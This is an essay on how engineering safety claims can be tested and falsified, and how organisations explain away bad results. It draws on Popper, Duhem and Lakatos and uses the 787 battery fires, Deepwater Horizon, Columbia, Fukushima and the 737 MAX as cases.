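On 7 January 2013, after the passengers had left, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A mechanic found one of the airplane's two large lithium-ion batteries on fire, and a firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. In both batteries, cells had vented their contents through a safety opening. The FAA grounded the American 787s.

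The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing had predicted a battery would vent about once in ten million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed.

At one event in ten million hours, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours is *m* = 0.0052. The chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) ≈ *m*²/2 ≈ 0.0000135,

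or about one in 74,000. Boeing's prediction therefore fails under any sensible falsifying rule.

A defender could object that people did this calculation only because the batteries had failed, and that many other parts of the airplane could have failed instead. But even if Boeing had made 1,000 such predictions and all had been correct, the chance that any would look this bad after 52,000 hours would be only about one in 75.

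The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to measure a rate well, but with 95 per cent confidence the true rate was at least 68 times the prediction.

The prediction relied on data from GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had ever failed. That record could have been enough to support the prediction. A 787 battery has eight cells, so one venting in ten million battery hours means one in 80 million cell hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would have required 240 million failure-free cell hours, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years of continuous use.

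The weak point was the assumption that cells in an airplane would fail as rarely as cells in industry. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how heavily the two groups of cells were used or in what conditions. For example, only the airplane's cells went through repeated changes in altitude.

Boeing also assumed that if one cell overheated, the others wouldn't follow. It relied on a single documented test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but didn't vent. One success is very little evidence, because even if the overheating spread in half of all such cases, one test would miss it half the time.

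The conditions of the test also made a good result more likely. GS Yuasa ran it at the temperature of a typical flight, about 10 to 15°C, although the battery was supposed to work at up to 70°C. The company used a preproduction battery and didn't connect its case to an electrical ground, as the case is on the airplane. After the incidents, a laboratory working for NTSB repeated the test at 70°C, again without the ground connection, and all eight cells vented. The overheating also spread in two of three further tests by Japanese investigators. Rae and Alexander point out that regulators typically assume an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger, but the 2006 test gave them little reason to assume that.

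Boeing's engineers had decided that only overcharging could make a battery vent with fire, so they required the chance of overcharging to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The Boston fire began with a short circuit inside a cell, which refuted the assumption that overcharging was the only cause to worry about but did not refute the claim about overcharging itself.

### When the first refutation is the accident

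A crash can be the first evidence against a claim that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose Boeing says that a flight control system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, but the true rate is once in ten million. A fleet that flies three million hours a year would operate for more than three years, on average, before the first crash. Until then, the absence of crashes would seem to support the claim.

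A claim that a failure is extremely rare is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It is better than calling the accident "not credible", because after a crash the company has to give up its estimated failure rate, which may protect later passengers. But if only a catastrophe can refute the claim, nobody can find the error before it hurts someone.

Engineers can get earlier warnings from precursors, which are smaller and more frequent events that could lead to the accident. Suppose one battery venting in 100 would destroy an airplane. A claim of one such loss per billion hours then implies that a battery vents no more than once in ten million hours. Thirty million hours without a venting would support this, whereas testing the loss rate directly would take three billion hours without a loss. A venting could also refute the claim before any airplane crashed. The airline could decide in advance how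 many ventings to accept, as people do with safety performance indicators. But the calculation depends on the figure of one in 100, which also needs evidence.

In the same month as the nail test, a development battery for the 787 caught fire at the company designing its charger. Investigators never established the cause, but they suspected a short circuit in one cell followed by overcharging of at least one other. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the airplane's electrical system, most likely because of a short circuit. The manufacturers redesigned the battery after each event, mainly to protect it from harmful charging. Yet Boeing's safety assessment of September 2009 still assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others.

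Engineers can also test what happens after a failure instead of waiting for one. Boeing put the redesigned battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the airplane. The claim "if a cell overheats, the enclosure contains the fire" resembles Herley's repaired claim about lifeboats, which is about what happens when a ship sinks. Engineers can try to refute the battery claim by deliberately destroying a battery, however rarely cells overheat in service. The NTSB recommended such a test for new aircraft designs, under worst-case conditions.

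US rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. This gives engineers a chance to notice the first failure and repair it before a second one occurs, unless the same cause produces both at once.

Rushby argues that on the first day a regulator needs only enough confidence for a fleet's first six months, when few airplanes are flying, rather than for its whole lifetime. Failure-free service during those months then supports the next six. In the mathematical model he cites, the regulator must start at least 90 per cent confident that the system has no relevant faults. The number of failure-free flights so far should then be more than a tenth of the total expected by the end of the next stage. Just over 1,000 test flights would therefore support growth to 10,000 flights, which would support growth to nearly 100,000. If a fault appears, the regulator can order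 repairs or ground the fleet, as the FAA did with the 787.

The passengers in each stage are part of the test, though they may not know it. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that a regulator could openly set a looser requirement for a system's early life. People would then have to decide whether the added risk was acceptable, instead of relying on a number that the evidence couldn't support.

Some engineers would drop claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) wrote, "Best simply to give them up." Littlewood and Strigini still prefer to calculate, because the regulator should know if the result gives little reason for confidence before a system enters service. A company can follow both pieces of advice by keeping one failure in a billion hours as its design target and claiming only the rate that its record supports. After 100 million failure-free hours, it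 could claim a rate of about 30 failures per billion hours.

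## Four ways to explain away a bad test result

Even a company that claims only the failure rate its record supports can protect that claim by explaining away the bad results in the record. This breaks no rule of logic, because every test of a claim also depends on other assumptions.

### Which assumption was wrong?

Suppose engineers test the claim that a pump up to one metre above the infusion site never over-delivers by more than 10 per cent. They hang the pump a metre up, disable the main valve and find 30 per cent too much on the scales. To predict a result within the limit, they needed the claim and at least four auxiliary assumptions: the scales were accurate, the pump hung no higher than a metre, someone had programmed the right rate, and the tubing was a type on the label. If C is the claim, A₁ to A₄ are the assumptions and O is a result within the limit, they reasoned that

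if C, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are all true, then O.

O didn't happen, so at least one of the five is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The claim is true in 15 of the 31 combinations of true and false that fit the result.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated it in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Some physicists thought this proved that light doesn't consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles, and that those assumptions could be wrong instead.

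Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Engineers are often closer to the watchmaker because they can check their assumptions separately. They can put a known weight on the scales and run a tape measure up to the pump. If all four assumptions pass their checks, the only remaining explanation for the bad result is that the claim is false. Each check relies on further assumptions, such as that the known weight is correct, but the engineers soon reach ones that nobody has any reason to doubt.

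When such checks run out, Duhem thought that physicists rely on "good sense", which doesn't convince everyone at the same time. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory with one correction after another, and gave up only after Foucault's experiment. Ivanova, a philosopher at Cambridge, notes that Duhem had no rule for when a scientist should make a radical change and when a conservative one. (Bayesians divide the blame according to how probable each assumption was beforehand.)

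### Popper's four stratagems

In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper imagines an objection from a conventionalist, someone who regards the laws of nature as human conventions that no experiment can overturn. The conventionalist lists four ways to deal with an experiment that seems to contradict a theory. He can add an ad hoc hypothesis (one made up for the occasion), change the definition of a term, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who sees a conflict, since someone cleverer may one day derive the result from the theory.

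Popper called these objections "incontestable". He responded by deciding not to save theories by such "conventionalist stratagems", and he proposed a rule against each. The table applies them to the pump, with invented replies. The documented cases come from Rae and Alexander.

| Stratagem | Manufacturer's reply to the pump test | Documented case | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hypothesis | Static electricity made the scales read high. | Deepwater Horizon: the crew blamed rising pressure on a "bladder effect". | Accept a new hypothesis only if it makes the theory easier to test. |
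| Change a definition | Over-delivery means harm to a patient, and this was water in a beaker. | Space Shuttle: NASA staff reclassified a foam strike as an "accepted risk". | Treat the altered theory as a new one and test it again. |
| Doubt the experimenter | The technician set the test up badly. | Deepwater Horizon: people blamed the laboratory's tests when cement samples were unstable. | Reject a repeatable experiment only because of a counter-experiment. |
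| Doubt the theorist | The reviewer doesn't understand our valve. We will explain the result later. | Challenger: people rejected unfavourable risk assessments by standards they didn't apply to favourable ones. | Disregard explanations that nobody has produced yet. |

The case of Challenger, an earlier shuttle lost in 1986, fits Popper's description only loosely. He was thinking of someone who promises a future explanation, whereas people at NASA demanded more rigour from the analysts who brought bad news.

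Under Popper's rule, the manufacturer may blame static electricity if it then earths the scales and repeats the test. The excess should disappear. If it doesn't, the static hypothesis has failed and the excess again counts against the manufacturer's claim. Saying only that "something must have disturbed the scales" doesn't satisfy the rule, because the engineers have no specific cause to test.

Astronomers have successfully rescued a theory in this way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers soon dropped the idea, mainly because nobody could explain why such a planet should be invisible. Boudry (2013) uses both cases in *The Hypothesis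 That Saves the Day* and points out that wanting to save a theory doesn't make the rescue illegitimate. A strong wish to save it is a reason for suspicion, but the hypothesis may still have consequences that others can test.

Boudry also reports objections to Popper's rule. A hypothesis that nobody can test today may become testable with a new instrument, and some hypotheses that added nothing testable to a theory have still led to progress. Philosophers disagree even about Popper's own example of a bad rescue, the hypothesis that moving objects contract slightly in their direction of travel. An untestable excuse can also be true. Static may really have disturbed the scales that day, even if nobody can reproduce it. But the manufacturer still has no evidence that the pump works, only a possible explanation of the excess.

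### Excuses that come with the claim

In a passage that Ondráček (2021) quotes in lecture slides, Popper wrote that any theory can be "immunized" against criticism, a term he credited to the philosopher Hans Albert. If scientists allowed this, every theory would become unfalsifiable, so he concluded that "we must exclude at least some immunizations". He wrote "at least some" because some rescues are good science, such as proposing Neptune to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

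Boudry and his colleague Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways of making a theory immune to refutation. An "immunizing strategy" is an argument a defender brings in from outside the theory. An epistemic "defence mechanism" is part of the theory's structure, so the excuse is available before anything goes wrong. Blaming static electricity is an immunizing strategy, because static electricity isn't part of the claim about the pump.

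A safety claim can have a defence mechanism too. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the pump never over-delivers when nurses use it correctly, and investigators judge correct use by what happened to the patient. Every overdose then counts as incorrect use. Boudry describes the same defence of healing rituals. If the patient doesn't recover, believers conclude that somebody performed the ritual wrongly, and their only evidence is that the patient is still ill. To make the pump claim testable, the manufacturer has to define correct use so that an investigator can check it from the pump's log without knowing what happened to the patient.

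Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, sorts these devices into five types, with examples mostly from pseudoscience:

- **Moving targets:** defenders water down a claim after it fails. When Christ didn't return in 1873–74 as they had predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had returned invisibly.
- **Causes inferred from their effects:** a water diviner explained that he left out his failures because his powers weren't working at those times.
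- **Conspiracy thinking:** believers treat contrary evidence as a sign of how well the conspirators have covered their tracks.
- **Changing the rules:** some alternative therapists say that every patient is unique, so that no clinical trial could count against their treatment.
- **Invisible escape clauses:** parapsychologists have suggested that sceptical observers give off a force that cancels psychic powers.

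The diviner's excuse is the easiest to find in engineering. A test team makes the same excuse if it declares a run invalid whenever the product fails, but never when it passes.

Boudry concedes that the distinction between strategies and defence mechanisms often blurs, because an excuse invented to save a theory can gradually become part of it. This happened with the excuses for foam loss on the Space Shuttle.

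### The bladder effect

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to close off an exploratory oil well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas burst up through the well and exploded. Eleven people died, the rig sank, and the spill was one of the largest in history. The crew had relied on a claim that cement at the bottom of the well was keeping the oil and gas out.

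A laboratory had tested samples of the nitrogen-foamed cement twice in February and twice in April. The mixture was unstable in the first three tests. According to Rae and Alexander, people blamed this on the tests rather than the cement. The laboratory completed the fourth test only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well.

On the day of the accident, the crew ran a "negative pressure test". The crew was supposed to lower the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and check that it stayed there, as it should if the cement was sound. If the pressure rose or fluid flowed out, something was getting past the cement. On the first attempt, the crew couldn't get the pressure down to zero, and it rose again. On the second and third attempts, they reached zero, but the pressure still rose.

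The crew decided that pressure in the riser, a wider pipe surrounding the drill pipe, was squeezing the drill pipe like a bladder. They repeated the test on the kill line, one of several narrower pipes into the same well, and counted it as a pass because the pressure there stayed low. Testing on the kill line was a valid procedure, but it made sense only if the kill line and the drill pipe were at the same pressure. The drill pipe was at high pressure throughout, so the second test was not an independent check on the bladder effect, though it might look like one.

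Someone could have checked the bladder effect by asking an expert. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a law firm's summary of the official investigation, states that every industry expert the investigators met dismissed it as fiction. BP's vice president for drilling was on the rig during the test, but nobody consulted him. When one of BP's managers on the rig offered the explanation in an email less than a week after the blowout, the vice president replied with a long string of question marks.

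A team had also been on the rig, ready to survey the cement more directly with instruments, but managers sent it back to shore after deciding to rely on the pressure test alone. The crew therefore had no other evidence about the cement with which to check an explanation for the failed test.

Rae and Alexander call repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result "double dipping". To see why it matters, suppose that a test detects bad cement 80 per cent of the time. One test misses the problem one time in five. If the crew can repeat the test up to three times and stop at the first pass, the chance that bad cement passes rises to

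1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or almost one in two. This assumes that the results are independent. The crew can repeat a test safely if it counts every result. If the same test wrongly fails good cement 10 per cent of the time, three failures in a row are about 500 times as likely with bad cement as with good.

### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the left wing.

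NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, showed that the tank did not meet this requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reported that technicians had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles afterwards. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance.

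The requirement stayed the same, but NASA staff gradually changed which breaches they treated as serious. On the programme's seventh flight, a piece of foam came off the same part of the tank as the piece that later destroyed Columbia. NASA recorded this as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff could close only after proving that it did not threaten safety. They closed it at the review before the next flight, where they discussed repairing the damage but not the future risk.

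After a later flight with considerable tile damage, NASA closed another anomaly on the grounds that the damage was no worse than on previous flights. It was now comparing the damage with past damage instead of with the requirement, which allowed none. When foam caused the largest area of tile damage so far, NASA recorded it as an "accepted risk". Each decision became a reason for the next. By Columbia's last flight, an engineer who called foam a danger would have had to contradict a series of reviews, including some he had probably taken part in.

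After another foam loss in 2002, NASA staff also supported the new position with a report that put the chance of the same area shedding no foam on a flight at 99 per cent. The analysts had left out several known losses, averaged the left side of the tank with the right, and counted flights with no record as flights without a loss. At least four of the roughly 110 flights up to then had lost foam from the left side, nearly four times the 1 per cent rate implied by the report. A review after the accident estimated the chance of a loss at about 10 per cent per flight.

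On the second day of Columbia's last mission, staff studying photographs of the launch saw that the foam had struck the wing. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted a dangerous amount. The team believed that Crater tended to overestimate damage, and used engineering judgement to conclude that the damage was acceptable.

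The team had good reasons to doubt the model. The piece of foam was far outside the range for which engineers had validated Crater, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. The board also found Crater inadequate for evaluating debris damage, according to a list of findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. But these reasons don't show that the true damage was smaller than predicted. If a model is unreliable for pieces of that size, the damage could also be larger, so the team should have been less certain in both directions.

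The team knew its findings were uncertain and asked for photographs of the wing from outside NASA, but nobody passed the request on. The findings sounded even more certain by the time they reached the managers, who had said before any analysis began that they thought the strike was harmless. The managers also required the engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, but without photographs the engineers had little evidence.

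### Rae and Alexander's study

Rae and Alexander chose two accidents in which mistaken beliefs about safety played a significant part: the Boeing 787 battery failures and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. They looked for safety activities that had left people confident without good reason. For each accident, they used at least one official report and other documents, such as interview transcripts and earlier safety analyses, to list every safety activity and collect everything written about it.

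They called an activity probatively blind if someone had carried it out at a particular time, people had intended it to provide new information about safety or believed that it did, and it had not changed what the organisation believed. For this study, the documents also had to link the activity to a cause of the accident.

They then tried four other explanations, which they called alternative templates: nobody had carried out the activity, people had learned about the danger from it but failed to act, nobody had expected to learn anything from it, or it had nothing to do with the accident. Each differs from probative blindness in exactly one condition. They kept only the activities that none of the four explained, including the cement tests, the pressure tests and the shuttle reviews. Finally, they coded every passage about those activities, labelling the ideas in the text and grouping the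 labels into themes.

The cases involved four mechanisms. In some, analysts made mistakes and missed the hazard. In others, they found a problem but blamed it on the test, as on Deepwater Horizon, or changed the pass criteria after seeing the result. Sometimes people examined bad news more critically than good news, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. And sometimes the analysts were unsure, but the summaries that decision-makers read left out their doubts.

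Popper's list doesn't include doubts that people lose track of before answering them, although he never claimed it was complete. In Australia, installers died after the government began paying for home insulation. Two of them were electrocuted while fixing reflective foil with metal staples. In February 2009, months before the first death, industry representatives had told officials about similar deaths in New Zealand. Nobody disputed the information or blamed its source. The officials didn't ask for more details, and after a series of workshops they left workplace safety out of the project's list of risks.

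A badly designed test can miss defects, leaving no bad result to explain away. GS Yuasa scanned every 787 battery for manufacturing defects and rejected less than 1 per cent. After the fires, investigators found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show the wrinkles and stray particles it was supposed to find.

The study can't show how often explaining away a result leads to harm. All four cases are well-known failures, so Rae and Alexander already knew the danger was real. They had no comparison group of projects in which engineers blamed the test and were right. They also took the causal claims in the accident reports at face value, though these too were written by people who knew the outcome. Rae and Alexander acknowledge that the mechanisms are visible only in hindsight, and they present their account of the causes as cautious hypotheses.

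Their third condition also makes the idea harder to use before an accident. If everyone expects a good pump to pass a demanding test and it does, the result may change nobody's mind even though nothing is wrong with the test. This hardly matters in the four accidents, because there was a real danger to find. Rae and Alexander hope to study ordinary projects by looking for activities that leave beliefs unchanged. They would also need to ask whether a bad result would have changed those beliefs.

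### When it is right to doubt a test

Engineers can object that they would make no progress if they accepted every bad result. Instruments drift, technicians connect the wrong hose, and a laboratory can spoil a good sample. A crew that abandoned a well after every strange pressure reading would abandon many sound wells. Popper allowed scientists to treat a single measurement that nobody can repeat as a mistake. He also thought physicists were sometimes right to distrust observers who reported occult phenomena.

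The objection is correct, but it applies equally to good results. GS Yuasa's 787 battery passed a nail test under mild conditions, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA didn't find the mistaken assumption based on that result. On Deepwater Horizon, people questioned the test conditions as soon as the cement samples failed. Reviewers who treated passes and failures alike would have examined the conditions in both cases.

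Doubting only the bad results distorts a test record, even if every doubt is justified. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and gets 10 bad results, and that half of the good results and half of the bad ones came from tests that were badly set up. If engineers check the set-up only after a bad result, they discard five tests, leaving five bad results in 95, or 5.3 per cent. If they check all 100, they also discard 45 good results, leaving five bad results in 50, or 10 per cent. The selective checks almost halve the apparent failure rate, even though every discarded test was badly set up.

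Equal treatment isn't enough if the reason for the doubt is itself a guess. Duhem takes a rule from the physiologist Claude Bernard. If a physiologist cuts a nerve root that he believes controls movement in part of the body, and that part still twitches, he has to report it. He may not blame some secondary cause "unless some special experiment has given evidence of this cause". By that rule, the crew on Deepwater Horizon needed separate evidence that the riser could squeeze the drill pipe before using the idea to dismiss three bad readings. Similarly, Boudry argues that a scientist who sees something unexpected through a microscope can reasonably suspect a faulty preparation, because she has other ways to check the preparation.

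Even a well-founded doubt only removes the bad result. If the engineers earth the scales and find that static did make them read high, they know that the first test was worthless, but not whether the pump keeps within its limit when everything else is as it should be. To find out, they have to run the test again and accept that result. The shuttle programme used doubts about Crater to replace a prediction of dangerous damage with a finding of acceptable damage, without any new observation of the wing.

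Physicists can safely leave such questions open. Popper recognised, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that scientists keep a theory despite failed predictions when they have nothing better to replace it with. Biot could repair the projectile theory for years without endangering anybody. A drilling crew has to decide what to do next, but even without a better theory of the well, it can decide to wait and keep the well under control until someone finds out why the pressure is rising.

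## Assumptions added after an accident

After an accident, hundreds of similar machines may still be running, and someone has to decide within days whether to stop them all. That decision usually rests on an explanation of the accident, which often adds an assumption to the safety argument. Suppose free flow from a pump kills a patient, and the manufacturer announces that the pump is safe as long as staff replace the tubing every week. If worn tubing caused the death, the new assumption corrects the argument and may save the next patient. If nobody has examined the tubing, the manufacturer may only have picked a condition that this ward happened not to meet.

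### Four defences of nuclear risk assessment

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled backup generators, and three of the six reactors melted down. Before the accident, people often put the chance of a severe accident at one in 100,000 per reactor per year. Downer, a social scientist at the University of Bristol, asked how such calculations stayed credible. He read what officials, engineers and journalists wrote about the accident and found four overlapping defences of them.

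In the *interpretive defence*, people deny that the assessment failed. The American Nuclear Society suggested that Fukushima could be considered a "success", given that its designers had not planned for a disaster on that scale. A plant's design basis is the set of conditions that engineers assume when they design and assess it. If the design basis covers floods of up to ten metres and a 15-metre wave arrives, the assessors can reply that they never claimed the plant would survive a wave that high. This reply resembles calling an accident "not credible", except that the limit was written down beforehand.

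Downer accepts this defence for engineers who built what the specification required, but not for the assessment as a whole, because choosing a realistic design basis is part of assessing the risk. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) adds that geologists knew a similar tsunami had struck the same area in 869, and that their data suggested one about every thousand years. If such a wave was enough to cause a meltdown, the tsunami risk alone made a severe accident about 100 times as likely as the usual figure implied.

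People who use the *relevance defence* concede that this assessment failed but deny that the failure counts against any other. The columnist George Monbiot called Fukushima "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features", and many others blamed Japan's regulators. Downer answers that the reactors were an American design, the General Electric Mark 1, which was still in use at 23 American plants. Regulators in several countries had approved it and periodically reassessed it with newer methods. He also recalls that in 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the design of one Soviet reactor type made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible". Three years later a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl, and Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

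A rough calculation shows how such exclusions can protect a claimed accident rate. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so at one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years we would expect 0.145 accidents. There had been at least three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of three or more at that rate is about one in 2,200. If we exclude Three Mile Island as an early problem with a new technology and Chernobyl as specific to the Soviet Union, only Fukushima remains. The chance of at least one accident is about 13.5 per cent, so Fukushima looks like ordinary bad luck. If we also exclude Fukushima as specific to Japan, no accidents remain to count against the claimed rate.

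Excluding an accident can still be justified, because reactor designs differ. But anyone who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the accident-free years of reactors of the same type.

The *compliance defence* is the claim that the calculations were sound but people broke the rules. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had covered up breaches for years and had reportedly hidden data about cracks in important pipes, and investigators for the Japanese parliament called the disaster "man-made". Downer agrees that misconduct probably contributed, but he objects that an assessment has to allow for people breaking rules, just as it allows for earthquakes. If the claimed rate is one accident in 100,000 years, even very rare lapses matter. Rulebooks also can't cover every situation, so operators sometimes have to decide for themselves what a rule requires.

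Downer compares accidents to crimes. Any particular crime could have been avoided, but that doesn't mean a country can abolish crime. Similarly, evidence that better management would have prevented Fukushima doesn't show that better management can prevent every meltdown.

People who use the *redemption defence* admit that the assessment was wrong but say that experts have now corrected it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, found after a quick review that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began revising them to account for flooding. Downer expects such reviews to improve assessments, but thinks nobody can know by how much. The next accident might begin with a burst dam or something nobody has considered. He also doubts that all the promised corrections were made. In February 2012 the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia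 without a binding commitment to make the changes that came out of its Fukushima work, and its chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

Downer's examples show that people used these arguments, but he didn't count how often they did or measure whom the arguments persuaded. He points out that the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose from 547 to 558 in the year after the accident. Governments may have had other reasons to build them, and Germany closed eight of its 17 plants within months.

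Downer's reply to the redemption defence also carries a risk. If a critic rejects every correction because some unknown error may remain, no correction could count against the critic's view. Downer does not go that far, since he allows that experts might achieve adequate assessments by learning from failures, but he asks how many accidents that would take.

### Learning from failure

Engineers can reply that this is how every technology became safer. When two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators suspected that repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. They put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin split. Manufacturers have designed airliners to resist this kind of fatigue ever since. Investigators would have had no reason to run the test if they had treated each crash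 as proof that nobody can assess an airplane's safety.

Downer agrees that airliners became reliable in this way, but it took billions of flights and thousands of accidents, and the public tolerated a great deal of risk in the early decades. Airliner designs also changed slowly enough for old lessons to apply to new models. The nuclear industry has few accidents to learn from, and a single accident can force the evacuation of a whole region.

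The industry can also learn from smaller events. In 2007, an earthquake exceeded what engineers had planned for at another Japanese plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and damaged it. Several analysts then warned that Fukushima was vulnerable to earthquakes, and according to Downer, officials answered with much the same arguments they used again in 2011. Learning from failure is therefore a good defence only if the industry can show that it does so.

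### When is an added assumption legitimate?

Popper required that a new assumption make the theory easier to test. The manufacturer's condition about tubing meets this requirement because a laboratory can run the same pump with old and new tubing.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a stricter test than Popper's. In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he argued that scientists may protect a theory's central ideas by changing the assumptions around them. He called a series of such changes progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain awkward facts after they are discovered. Both of Le Verrier's unseen planets satisfied Popper's rule because astronomers could search for them, but only Neptune passed Lakatos's test, since it was the only one they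 found.

The Comet investigators' explanation also met Lakatos's standard, since it made a new prediction, that an undamaged airplane would crack in the tank. The claim "We have fixed the problem, so there won't be another accident" is much weaker because it predicts nothing new. The original safety claim already implied that there would be no accident.

Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating series of theories. He accepted that such a series could recover, so nobody can be sure at the time whether to abandon it. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that under a standard without a time limit, nobody ever has to stop. Lakatos's standard is therefore little help to an airline deciding whether to fly tomorrow.

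Adolf Grünbaum doubted that philosophers could define "ad hoc" neatly enough for such rules to work. His best-known example was the one Popper had used, the hypothesis that moving objects contract. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular arms of equal length and found no sign of the Earth's motion. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences. In 1959 Grünbaum pointed out that it did, because if the arms differed in length, the contraction would no longer hide changes in the Earth's speed. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published such an experiment in 1932, two years before Popper's book first appeared, and its result contradicted the hypothesis.

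Popper accepted the correction and replied that hypotheses can be more or less ad hoc. In 1976 Grünbaum went on to question whether anyone can compare the empirical content of two rival theories, as the definitions require.

The example shows that reviewers may call an assumption untestable only because they haven't thought of the test. Asking the company for a test is fairer, because the company knows the system best and wants to keep it running.

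### The 737 MAX between the two crashes

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS wrongly pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, the pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots were dealing with several other warnings.

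Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, in which part of the tail moves without a command and pitches the airplane up or down. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

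Later that month, American Airlines pilots confronted Boeing about reports that a single failed part could set off MCAS. A Boeing official answered that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system", so the pilot was the backup. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two congressmen that the crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

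Some evidence supported blaming the pilots. On the airplane's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Boeing was also preparing to change MCAS, for instance so that it would activate only once. Engineers could test that change, and an official expected it to take about six weeks. But the airplanes kept flying in the meantime, and the case for allowing this depended on the new assumption that crews who had read the directive would respond in time.

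That assumption is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Researchers could have tested it by having ordinary crews read the directive, then setting off MCAS and all the other warnings in a simulator. The 2012 result already gave some reason to expect failures. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed the diagnosis.

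Calling the earlier crash a "one off" implied that it would not happen again, which the Ethiopian Airlines crash contradicted on 10 March 2019. The explanation "poor pilot performance" could also have been tested if someone had stated what an adequate pilot would do and how quickly.

FAA analysts had also estimated that, without a fix for the flaw, the MAX would have at least 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a 4,800-airplane fleet, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Records of a U.S. House hearing date the assessment to 3 December 2018, and Good Morning America put the life of the fleet at about 45 years. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the committee that held the hearing, said the analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

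If each airplane flew for 30 years, this estimate of 15 crashes would imply roughly one crash per 9,600 airplane-years. At about 3,500 flight hours a year, that is about 30 times the one-per-billion-hours rate that engineers use as a guide for catastrophic failures. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying between 3 December and 10 March, so together they flew for at most about 106 airplane-years. The chance of a crash in that time would have been about one in 90.

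FAA administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision not to ground the MAX immediately. Aerospace America reports that the agency had relied on the emergency directive. If the directive had worked, the chance of a crash would have been well below one in 90. One crash at those odds could still be bad luck, but it is evidence that the analysts had expected too much of the crews and that the directive helped less than the FAA had assumed.

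The FAA reviewed MCAS in early 2019, and a draft of its report concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. That conclusion was about process, so it couldn't show whether the next crew would respond in time.

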